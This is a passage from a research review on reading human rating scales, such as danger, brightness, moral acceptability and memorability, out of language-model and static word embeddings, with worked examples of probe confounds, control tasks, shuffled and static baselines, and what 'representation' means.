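| word2vec | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| BERT Base, averaged | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| BERT Base, prompted | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| BERT Large, averaged | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| BERT Large, prompted | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Naming the feature in the prompt didn't help and, for shape with BERT Large, made the prediction much worse. The prompt "the brightness of" did no better than "the color of". These results don't contradict Tikhomirova and Wulff's finding that a template improves decoding, because they compared the template with the word alone, while Carter and colleagues compared their prompts with an average over many sentences. Carter and colleagues also used only the last layer, which was never the best layer in Tikhomirova and Wulff's results.

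The choice of nouns mattered more than the prompt. Brightness is hard to decode across Binder's nouns, probably because most of them, such as "chair", have no typical brightness and are rated near the middle. The good score of 0.59 on the other list is imprecise because the list has only 42 nouns (95% confidence interval about 0.37 to 0.76). For shape, adding abstract nouns raised the score for averaged BERT Large vectors from 0.72 to 0.83. Separating concrete words from abstract ones therefore helps embeddings predict this visual scale, but most of their success remains without it.

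In a second experiment, Carter and colleagues predicted the brightness of phrases that paired each of the 42 nouns with "light", "dark" and "heavy". The "heavy" phrases stood in for the noun alone. The word2vec input was the adjective's and noun's vectors concatenated, and the BERT input was the marker's vector for the phrase, with or without a prompt.

| Input | "dark" phrases | "light" phrases |
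|---|---|---|
| word2vec, two vectors | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BERT Base, phrase alone | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| BERT Base, "the brightness of" | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| BERT Large, phrase alone | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| BERT Large, "the brightness of" | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Word2vec did significantly better than BERT with the phrase alone. But in the first experiment the same static vectors predicted almost nothing about the brightness of new nouns. They probably did better in the second because every noun in its test phrases had also appeared in training with another adjective. A network trained on "light charcoal" could recognise the vector for "charcoal" and use what it had learned to predict the rating of "dark charcoal". BERT's single vector for the phrase would make the noun harder to recognise. Carter and colleagues' baseline with no information about meaning scored zero, but it treated each phrase as a separate item,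 so it couldn't recognise nouns from training. A baseline with one code for each adjective and one for each noun would have been a better test.

As in the human ratings, adjectives changed the predicted ratings for "paint" more than those for "charcoal". Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that embeddings reflect the flexible way people combine concepts. With word2vec, however, the vector for "dark" is the same beside every noun, so the pattern must come from the network. The network's last step maps every prediction to between 0 and 1, which by itself makes adjectives change the ratings less for things that are already very light or dark.

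### Applying a word-level readout to one occurrence

No published ratings cover all of Binder's scales for words in sentences. Researchers can instead fit the readout to ordinary word ratings and then apply it to the vector of a single occurrence of a word. Turton and colleagues tested this indirectly by using the predicted ratings to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 68% using BERT's own vectors, so the 65 predicted ratings kept about as much information about the word's sense as the full vector.

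*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* applied the approach to the word "fire". The researchers sorted occurrences of the word into five groups by their BERT vectors, predicted Binder's ratings for each group, and listed the scales on which each group most exceeded the others. Four of the groups had clear uses:

| Use of "fire" | Scales on which it stood out |
|---|---|
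| destructive, as in arson | Unpleasant, Fearful, Sad, Consequential, Harm |
| cooking or cosy | Pleasant, Needs, Happy, Near, Temperature |
| artillery | UpperLimb, Communication, Social, Audition, Head |
| figurative | Color, Needs, Harm, Cognition, Temperature |

The first two rows look right for the two knives. But artillery fire stood out for sound and arm movements but not harm, while figurative fire did stand out for harm. The readout seems to respond to context, but its ratings are not always sensible.

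The same study also tested word order, using 486 English sentences and versions with the subject and object swapped. For example, "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". The same noun got higher predicted ratings on scales such as Human, Body and Biomotion (the movement of living things) as the subject than as the object. A classifier given the predicted ratings could tell subjects from objects 80% of the time in the original sentences and 73% of the time in the swapped ones.

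The change may not mean that the model treats a subject as more animate, because subjects in ordinary text are usually people or animals and the readout could have learned a direction that partly marks grammatical position. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which from the readout. However, people also tend to rate subjects as more animate. In an earlier experiment by Kako, they read "The rom mecked the zarg", in which both nouns are made up, and rated "rom" as more animate than "zarg".

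### A moral direction in sentence embeddings

The best-known attempt to find a rating scale in sentence embeddings concerns right and wrong. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, started from a set of verbs that an earlier study had found to be positive, neutral or negative, such as "help" and "steal". They put each verb into several question templates, such as "Should I steal?", and averaged the sentence embeddings that Sentence-BERT gave for the questions. They then found the direction m along which the verbs' vectors varied most, which is called the first principal component. The score of any phrase with embedding u is

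score = u · m

divided by the size of the most extreme score, so that "kill people" gets −1.

They compared the scores with the answers of 29 students and 234 online workers to 117 yes-or-no questions of the same kind, rescaled so that −1 meant everyone said no. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79. The method uses no human ratings to set the direction, but the choice of verbs helps set it, much as anchor words do. With random verbs, the direction explained 15% of the variation between vectors instead of 26%, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers.

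| Phrase | Score | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The score for "killing time" shows that the method doesn't just look up the verb. But people see a large moral difference between helping old people and helping a thief, and the two get nearly the same score. In another test with 966 pairs of statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the direction correctly identified the more acceptable one 84% of the time.

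Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator. The filter removed candidate next words that would push the text's score below a threshold. With the strictest threshold, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 29%. The score is therefore useful, but this isn't evidence that either model relies on the direction, because the filter sits outside GPT-2 and takes its scores from a different model.

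Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, a group that included Schramowski, tried the method in five languages and found that it depends heavily on the sentence encoder. They compared multilingual models such as XLM-R with models trained on a single language. The table gives correlations with the human answers from the original study:

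| Sentence embedding | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, mean pooling | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| single-language models, mean pooling | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, after training on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| single-language models, after training on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

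So the claim that "BERT has a moral direction", which heads one of the original figures, describes BERT after further training. That training may have added the moral information or made existing information more prominent. A principal component is only the direction of greatest variation, which in pooled vectors could be unrelated to morality even if they contain moral information. Regressing the human answers on the pooled vectors would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither study did this.

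Hämmerl and colleagues also scored film subtitles and examined the translated pairs whose scores differed most. Many errors came from single words. The English part of XLM-R gave "Traitors like you!" a score of 0.72, probably because "like you" usually appears in friendly sentences. It gave "They're dying to meet you." a score of −0.31. The German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") scored 0.65, perhaps because XLM-R processed "Gift" as the English word. The researchers chose these pairs because their scores differed so much, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

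Negation was also a problem. To give the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey with published human answers from several countries, the researchers had to remove "not" and "never" from some statements and reverse the scores. Even then, no model's pattern of answers matched the average pattern in any country. Hämmerl and colleagues add that a single axis is a very simple picture of morality, and that the method scores every sentence, even those with no moral content. "They're dying to meet you" should probably be neutral, but a readout of pleasantness would score it high. Neither study tested how much of the moral score reflects pleasantness, the factor that dominated Osgood's ratings in 1957.

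The direction's scores were similar across languages, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.95 within XLM-R, but the test phrases were not designed to reveal cultural differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral judgments of 13 newer open-weight models differed substantially across six languages. Similar embedding scores across languages are therefore a poor guide to whether models will give similar answers when asked.

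### Remembering and reading sentences

The studies above all predict people's judgments about meaning, while *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) predicts their behaviour. One measure was memorability, which is how accurately people recognise a sentence when it appears again in a series. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56. The other was the time people spend on each word, measured by eye tracking or by self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see the next word.

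They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B to estimate these numbers, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples with the correct answers. The fine-tuning used a quarter of each dataset, between 108 and 625 examples, and the rest served as the test. The R² scores were:

| Measure | Prompt alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
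| word memorability | about 0 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| sentence memorability | about 0 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| self-paced reading times | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| eye-tracking reading times | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.57 |

Fine-tuning worked well for memorability. For eye-tracking, it improved GPT-4o-mini but made Gemma and Qwen worse than with a prompt alone. Prompting failed on memorability, which is not surprising because people's own guesses about which sentences are memorable correlate at only 0.24 with the measured scores.

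Memorability is partly related to meaning. A regression reached an R² of 0.32 for sentences using three predictors: the average memorability of a sentence's words, their average frequency, and the distance between the sentence's embedding and those of other sentences. Reading times depend much more on properties such as a word's length and frequency, so a model can predict them fairly well without representing what the sentence means.

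Clark and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples are enough because the models already contain the relevant information. This is plausible, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a good score afterwards doesn't show that a readout could have found the information in the original vectors. The evidence is more direct for self-paced reading, where a linear regression on contextual embeddings from an unchanged BERT did about as well as the fine-tuned models.

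## Checking whether a simpler explanation accounts for the score

A regression that predicts danger ratings for new words may be relying on a thing's category, another property such as size, how common the word is, or the words that usually surround it. Part of its score could also come from the regression's flexibility. Researchers call this kind of fitted model a probe. They have devised a check for each of these explanations, but one of the most popular checks is weak for ratings.

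### Category membership

Suppose people rate four predators and four household objects for danger from 1 to 5. One probe has learned only to distinguish the two categories, and it predicts the average rating of each item's category. Another also distinguishes the categories but reverses the order of the items within each one.

| Thing | Human rating | Category-only probe | Backwards probe |
|---|---|---|---|
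| tiger | 4.7 | 4 | 3.86 |
| wolf | 4.1 | 4 | 3.98 |
| hyena | 3.9 | 4 | 4.02 |
| fox | 3.3 | 4 | 4.14 |
| knife | 2.7 | 2 | 1.86 |
| scissors | 2.1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| kettle | 1.9 | 2 | 2.02 |
| cushion | 1.3 | 2 | 2.14 |

The gap between the two category averages accounts for 80% of the variance in the ratings (1.0 of 1.25), and differences within the categories account for the rest. The category-only probe therefore has an R² of 0.8, though it predicts the same rating for a tiger and a fox. The backwards probe has an R² of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, even though it ranks the fox as the most dangerous predator and the cushion as the most dangerous object.

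A within-category score shows that neither probe correctly predicts how ratings differ within a category. We subtract each category's average rating from its ratings and each category's average prediction from its predictions, then correlate the differences. The category-only predictions all become zero, so that probe scores 0, and the backwards probe scores −1. Reporting the share of rating variance that lies between categories also helps, because category labels alone could reach an R² equal to that share. On this list, a probe with an R² of 0.75 would do worse than the labels.

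Grand and colleagues tested animals, sports and weather separately, so a probe could not score well just by telling these categories apart. But a list of animals still contains groups, such as insects and large mammals, and a probe could get much of the order right by distinguishing these groups.

Static embeddings make it easy for a probe to rely on categories. In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) trained linear classifiers on four kinds of static embedding to predict which properties people had listed for things in McRae's norms. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average F1 was between 0.71 and 0.78 for seven categories, such as birds and weapons, and at most 0.37 for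 13 other properties. "Is dangerous" scored between 0.45 and 0.50 and "is large" between 0.40 and 0.44.

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that categories are easier to predict because their members have much else in common. Animals usually have legs and mouths, make sounds and can die, so many weak signals in the text add up, while white things may share nothing except being white. Part of the gap between categories and other properties may also come from the labels, because the researchers treated a thing as not dangerous if few people had listed "dangerous" for it.

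### Danger or general similarity

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tried to test whether word vectors encode a specific property or only general similarity. They started from another set of property lists, in which 30 people had described each of 638 things. They checked the negative examples because the lists left out some true properties. For example, people had listed "falcon" as a bird but not as an animal. They also added negatives by logic (food has no wheels) and asked online workers whether a property applied to a thing, with the answers "yes", "mostly", "possibly" and "no". They chose many of the things for this task because their vectors were close to those of positive examples.

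They then compared two ways of identifying, for example, dangerous things from word2vec vectors. The first used only overall similarity. It averaged the vectors of all the known dangerous things and called a new word dangerous if it was among the nearest neighbours of that average. The second used a trained classifier, either logistic regression (a linear readout for yes-or-no questions) or a small neural network. They tested the classifier on each word after training it on all the others. They reasoned that if only the classifier succeeded, the vectors probably contained the property itself.

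The table shows the reported F1 scores for the neighbour method and logistic regression. The first column is the F1 that a classifier would get by always answering "yes", calculated from the reported counts of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Always "yes" | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| dangerous, online workers' labels only | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
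| kills | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| has wheels | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| made of wood | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| black | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| red | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| yellow | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens expected the classifier to do well on danger, which affects how things behave and how people write about them, and badly on colours and materials. It did better than expected on black and wood, which they attribute to the categories of the things in the data. Most of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food, so a classifier could succeed by recognising animals. The sets labelled only by online workers don't have this bias, and the classifier still scored 0.86 on danger in those sets.

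The comparison with nearest neighbours makes the result for danger look stronger than it is. The neighbour method did worse than always answering "yes", so it is a poor measure of what similarity can achieve. It also relies on a single average, which suits only one kind of thing, and here it mostly found weapons. A classifier could do better by learning several categories, such as weapons, drugs and predators, without learning what they have in common. On the less biased set, the classifier scored 0.10 higher than always answering "yes".

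Individual words give better evidence that the classifiers learned more than categories. The classifiers labelled "rhinoceros" dangerous and "giraffe" and "zebra" not, and the neural network correctly labelled "imitation pistol" and "screwdriver" not dangerous. All of the classifiers recognised cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous, although these lie far from the weapons. However, these are only a few of the 215 words, and another test supports the simpler explanation. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on words that can name both, such as "chicken" and "rabbit". The classifiers recognised only the dominant sense, as expected if they had learned the category in which a word mostly appears.

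The best test items share the property but little else, or share nearly everything except the property. *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* (Sommerauer, 2022) uses flight as an example. An airplane and a bee have almost nothing in common except flying, while a seagull and a penguin are alike in most ways but only the seagull can fly.

### Leaving out whole categories

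Random test sets don't prevent a probe from relying on categories. If "wolf" is in the test set, "tiger" and "hyena" are probably in the training set, so a probe that has learned "predators are dangerous" will predict the rating for "wolf" well. A stricter test is to fit the probe on some categories, such as weapons, drugs and weather, and score it on another, such as animals. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to do this with a larger dataset. The probe can't use category labels to predict ratings in a category missing from its training data, so a good score would be strong evidence of a direction that represents danger in general.

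The score for the new category should include a measure of order, because R² can be negative even when a probe ranks the items correctly. Suppose a probe fitted on other things predicts every predator in the example exactly one point too low. It ranks all four correctly, and the only error is in how dangerous predators are as a group. But its squared error is 1 and the variance of the predators' ratings is only 0.25, so its R² is 1 − 1 / 0.25 = −3.

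A bad score is harder to interpret. The probe may have learned only categories, or there may have been too few training categories to separate danger from other features. If every dangerous thing in training is man-made, the regression could learn a mixture of danger and being man-made, even if the vector space has a clear direction for danger.

### Correlated scales and word frequency

A probe can also predict danger by predicting something correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with a text classifier trained on a main task that didn't require a certain concept, so its internal vectors lacked the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the main task, a probe for the concept was right about 50% of the time, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose as the concept and the main task became more closely correlated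 in the data. The vectors still lacked the concept, and the probe was predicting it from the main task's label.

A similar problem affects the size ratings in the Glasgow norms, which correlate at 0.51 with ratings of arousal. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.50 with the size ratings and 0.80 with the arousal ratings. The partial correlation estimates how closely predictions and size would agree among words of equal arousal:

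partial r = (r_ps − r_pa × r_sa) / √((1 − r_pa²)(1 − r_sa²))

Here p is the prediction, s the size rating and a the arousal rating. For this probe, the partial correlation between p and s, controlling for a, is (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.51) / √(0.36 × 0.74) = 0.18, so most of its success came from arousal. If its predictions had correlated with arousal at only 0.26, about the value expected from a probe that tracks only size, the partial correlation would have been 0.44.

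If the ratings on the other scale are noisy, a partial correlation removes only part of the confound. It can also remove part of the concept being decoded. A bear is more dangerous than a badger partly because it is bigger, so danger ratings with all the influence of size removed no longer measure what people mean by danger. Reporting both correlations is therefore more informative than treating the partial one as the true score.

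Word frequency needs its own check because it is related to many ratings and easy to predict from vectors. The simplest check is to rank the words by frequency and score that ranking as if it were a probe's output. In the study by Erk and Apidianaki, this baseline beat a direction fitted to the ratings alone. A second check is to compare regressions on frequency alone, on the vectors alone and on both together. If their R² scores are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50, the vectors add 0.30 to the score from frequency alone. The other 0.15 of the vectors' score could have come from frequency.

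The same comparison works for any simple predictor, such as word length or pleasantness, and several can go into the first regression together. But it covers only the confounds that the researcher thought of and has data for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany a concept without being necessary to it. Reading the harmless things that a probe rates as dangerous is an easy way to find such features. If they are insects, large machines or words from crime reports, the researcher has an idea of what to control for next.

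### How much the probe can memorise

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself and use the vectors only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

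| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned much of the task from the identities of the words. Making the probes smaller reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in training to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably help.

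Selectivity also changed how the layers ranked. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but much more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which may explain its small advantage in accuracy, rather than better information about grammar. Vectors from an untrained network gave an accuracy of 96.3% but a selectivity of only 20.6.

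*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control task measures only the probe. When the researchers replaced a trained model's vectors with those of a random model, control accuracy fell substantially under all the probing methods they tried. A probe can memorise a word's random label only if the vectors identify the word, and some vectors do this better than others. Low selectivity may therefore result from either vectors that distinguish words well or a probe that is too powerful.

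The control task doesn't work for most rating studies. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do better than chance on it only for words that occur in both the training and the test data. Most words in sentence data do, but a set of norms lists each word once, so a probe can't predict the random rating of a test word such as "wasp". Memorising words becomes a risk again when the same word appears in several contexts, as in the phrases that Carter and colleagues made with "light" and "dark". A control task there would give each noun a random brightness, use it in all of the noun's phrases, and check how well the network predicts it for the test phrases.

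### Why shuffled ratings are a weak control

Rating studies often use shuffled ratings instead of a control task, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did when they compared layers by selectivity. In their study, R² on the shuffled ratings, which they subtracted from the real R², ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. It was negative because the regression fitted noise, as it did with Chersoni and colleagues' random vectors. If the predictions are unrelated to the ratings, the squared error is the variance of the ratings plus the variance of the predictions, so R² is minus the ratio of the second to the first. A value of −0.58 means that the predictions varied 58% as much as the ratings, for no good reason. Subtracting a negative number raises the score. Suppose two layers had shuffled scores at the two ends of this range:

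| | Real R² | Shuffled R² | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.30 | −0.58 | 0.88 |
| Layer B | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

Layer B predicts the ratings twice as well as layer A, but layer A has higher selectivity because its regression fits more noise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a more flexible probe did better on the control task and so lost selectivity. When the control is shuffled ratings of words that each appear once, a more flexible probe does worse on it and gains selectivity, which is the opposite of the intended effect. This may partly explain why Tikhomirova and Wulff found different best layers by selectivity and by plain R². Their main result still holds, since context raised both measures by almost the same amount.

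*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which predicted the locations of cities, used 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets, instead of a difference. For squared errors, layer A would score 1 − 0.70 / 1.58 = 0.56 and layer B 1 − 0.40 / 1.01 = 0.60. This ranks the layers correctly, but layer A's score is still nearly twice its R². It is better to treat a negative shuffled R² as zero, or to use the shuffles only to test whether the real score could be due to chance, as Grand and colleagues did.

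Shuffling also can't show whether a probe relies on a correlated feature. Randomly reassigning the danger ratings breaks their relation to size, arousal and category too, so a probe that relied on any of these fails on the shuffled data. In the example with predators and household objects, the category-only probe would have an R² of 0.8 on the real ratings and about zero or less on the shuffled ones, which makes it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But with shuffled ratings, high selectivity shows only that the vectors contain something related to the property.

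Shuffling within categories is a more demanding control. If we shuffle the ratings separately for predators and household objects, each category keeps its average, so the category-only probe gets an R² of 0.8 on the shuffled ratings too, and its selectivity is zero. The same approach works for word frequency if we shuffle within bands of words with similar frequency.

### Word associations alone

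Researchers estimate how much of a score could come from word associations by running the same decoding on static embeddings of the same words, which is called a static baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists it among the standard comparisons, along with always giving the most common answer and probing a randomised version of the model.

In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), ridge regressions on static fastText vectors explained 3% of the variation in a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and about 1% of the variation in its position in the sentence. Both properties depend on the sentence, but a word's static vector is the same in every sentence. For ratings of meaning, though, the static baseline can be high.

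In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether static word embeddings could account for four published findings about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark had predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the internal vectors of Llama-2. Another group had reported a "pain axis" in 25 models, and a third had found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz used the same kind of linear decoder as each study but replaced the model's vectors with the average of the GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors for the words in each name or text.

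#### Places and dates

The data cover 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with about 7,000 of each in the test sets. Averaged static vectors reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. The published scores for Llama-2 were much higher, at 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84, and Barenholtz nearly reproduced the scores for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Most of this advantage came from placing items in the right group, such as a country or century. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death. Predicting year of death only from whether someone died before 500, from 500 to 1400, or after 1400 gives an R² of 0.80, about the same as Llama-2's. Barenholtz therefore also scored the predictions within countries and centuries.

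Barenholtz then tried a richer static baseline, because an average of the word vectors in a name can't distinguish between people or places that share the name. This baseline used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles from Wikipedia2Vec, a relative of word2vec. These vectors also involve no computation on the surrounding text. The table covers the places and figures that have such a vector, and the within-group columns give correlations.

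| Vector | Latitude R² | Within countries | Median error (km) | Year R² | Within centuries | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.13 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
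| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The article vectors matched Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. These properties can therefore be decoded well without any processing of context, provided the person or place has already been identified. The language models, by contrast, had to work out from the name alone which entity it meant. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test data.

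The article vectors match Pythia on R² but not on typical accuracy. Half of Pythia's predictions fell within 1,192 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia is usually much closer, but it must sometimes be very far off to have a similar R², which gives large errors heavy weight.

The low scores within centuries are also weaker evidence against a timeline than they seem. Llama-2's median error was 84 years, so even a model that represented time, but imprecisely, would fail to order people who died in the same century. Another of Barenholtz's analyses found more order within countries than the table shows. After removing from Llama-2's vectors everything a linear method could predict from the country, Barenholtz fitted a new probe to what was left. Its predictions correlated with latitude within countries at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the original probe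 on the same test places. The original probe could gain little by using this finer information, because almost all of its R² depended on getting the country right. For danger, this suggests scoring the first probe within groups and also fitting a second probe to each animal's difference from its group's average.

Every kind of vector did poorly when whole groups were left out of the fitting. When each continent was left out in turn, all the R² scores for coordinates were negative. When each of five periods was left out for year of death, the static vectors scored between −0.27 and −0.11, Pythia 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19. But these tests often require a probe to predict values outside the range it was fitted on. Every model's predictions for the Americas were off by more than 140 degrees of longitude, and the errors for year of death were largest for the earliest and latest periods. For people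 who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, about the same as when Barenholtz split the people at random. Danger ratings in different categories usually overlap, so leaving out a category should be a fairer test for them.

#### Pain and emotion

The study of the pain axis compared sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" with sentences about fear, neutral events and other states without pain. It scored each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance. On the main set, averaged static word vectors got 0.85–0.88, and the best layers of the 25 language models got between 0.91 and 1.00. An earlier review tested simple keyword methods, which reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the models were doing more than reacting to words. Static vectors closed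 about half of the gap between the keywords and the models, so the keyword test was weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seemed.

The language models did clearly better than the static vectors on other comparisons. Their directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in all 25 models, while the static vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66–0.71. A static direction for pain seems to partly track intensity, much as a danger direction might partly track arousal.

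For emotions, the original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions. The instructions forbade naming the emotion or using direct synonyms, to rule out a direction that only responds to emotion words. Averaged static vectors still separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84–0.88 on new topics, and chose the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Directions built from the static vector for the emotion word alone, with no stories, reached an AUC of 0.75–0.80. The stories evidently still contained words associated with each emotion, such as "funeral" for grief.

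Stories written under such a ban may be unusual, so Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. These results show that banning words doesn't exclude word associations, but they don't allow a direct comparison with Claude because the stories differ from the original ones.

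#### What the baseline leaves undecided

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest one tested was Llama-2-7B, and the strongest claims in the literature concern much larger models. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so it probably understates what word associations can do. Barenholtz suggests that richer associations could produce the language models' remaining advantage, since people from the same century share a vocabulary, but the experiments don't distinguish this explanation from a different kind of representation. Comparing sets of vectors also can't show whether a model uses the information in them.

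The evidence that language models predict danger and similar ratings better than static vectors is mixed. BERT only tied with a version of word2vec in the study by Chersoni and colleagues, but it did much better than a static embedding in the study by Turton and colleagues, where the context changes the rating. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the words suggest a different rating from the correct one. For danger, a test could compare "the bear chased the man" with "the man chased the bear". The two sentences have the same averaged static vector, so if a probe on a language model's vectors correctly rates the man as in more danger in the first, the difference must come from how the model processed the sentence.

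## What it takes to say a model represents a concept

Even if a probe for danger passes every check for a simpler explanation, researchers could still disagree about whether the model represents danger, because they mean different things by "represents". According to *Representations in Minds and Brains*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers across the cognitive sciences and concluded that those researchers use "representation" in a confused and unclear way.

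The philosopher Rosa Cao's slides *What are representations for?* (2022) list several meanings of "representation". Neuroscientists often mean a pattern of activity that varies with something of interest. Philosophers and psychologists more often mean something that plays a particular role in a system, such as carrying information for a user. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for any vector between a network's input and its output. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that neural networks trivially have representations under that definition.

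### Information alone

On the most permissive view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that there would then be "no special barrier" to language models representing the world, since a successful probe shows that their vectors carry information about it.

Yetman measures this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

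I(danger, state) = H(danger) − H(danger | state)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four of eight animals are dangerous, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen one is dangerous is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose a model state is on for three of the dangerous animals and one of the harmless ones. Knowing whether the state is on reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits, so the state carries 0.19 bits of information about danger.

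Any amount of information above zero counts, and that is very easy to achieve. In almost any list of animals, the dangerous ones will happen to have slightly longer or shorter names on average than the harmless ones. The number of letters in a name then carries information about danger, but nobody would say it represents danger.

A stricter version requires the information to be easy to extract. The nerve cells leading out of the eye carry all the information that the visual system can use, including whether someone is looking at a tiger, but no single later cell could easily extract that. According to *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), some neuroscientists therefore call a property explicitly represented only if a linear readout can recover it. Grand and colleagues' claim that the geometry of word vectors "explicitly represents" knowledge fits this definition, because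 projection is a linear readout.

The stricter version still admits some odd cases. A spreadsheet could list, for each animal, the logarithms of how often its name occurs near "dangerous" and near "safe". Subtracting the second column from the first is a linear readout that orders the animals much as GloVe does, so by this standard the spreadsheet explicitly represents danger too.

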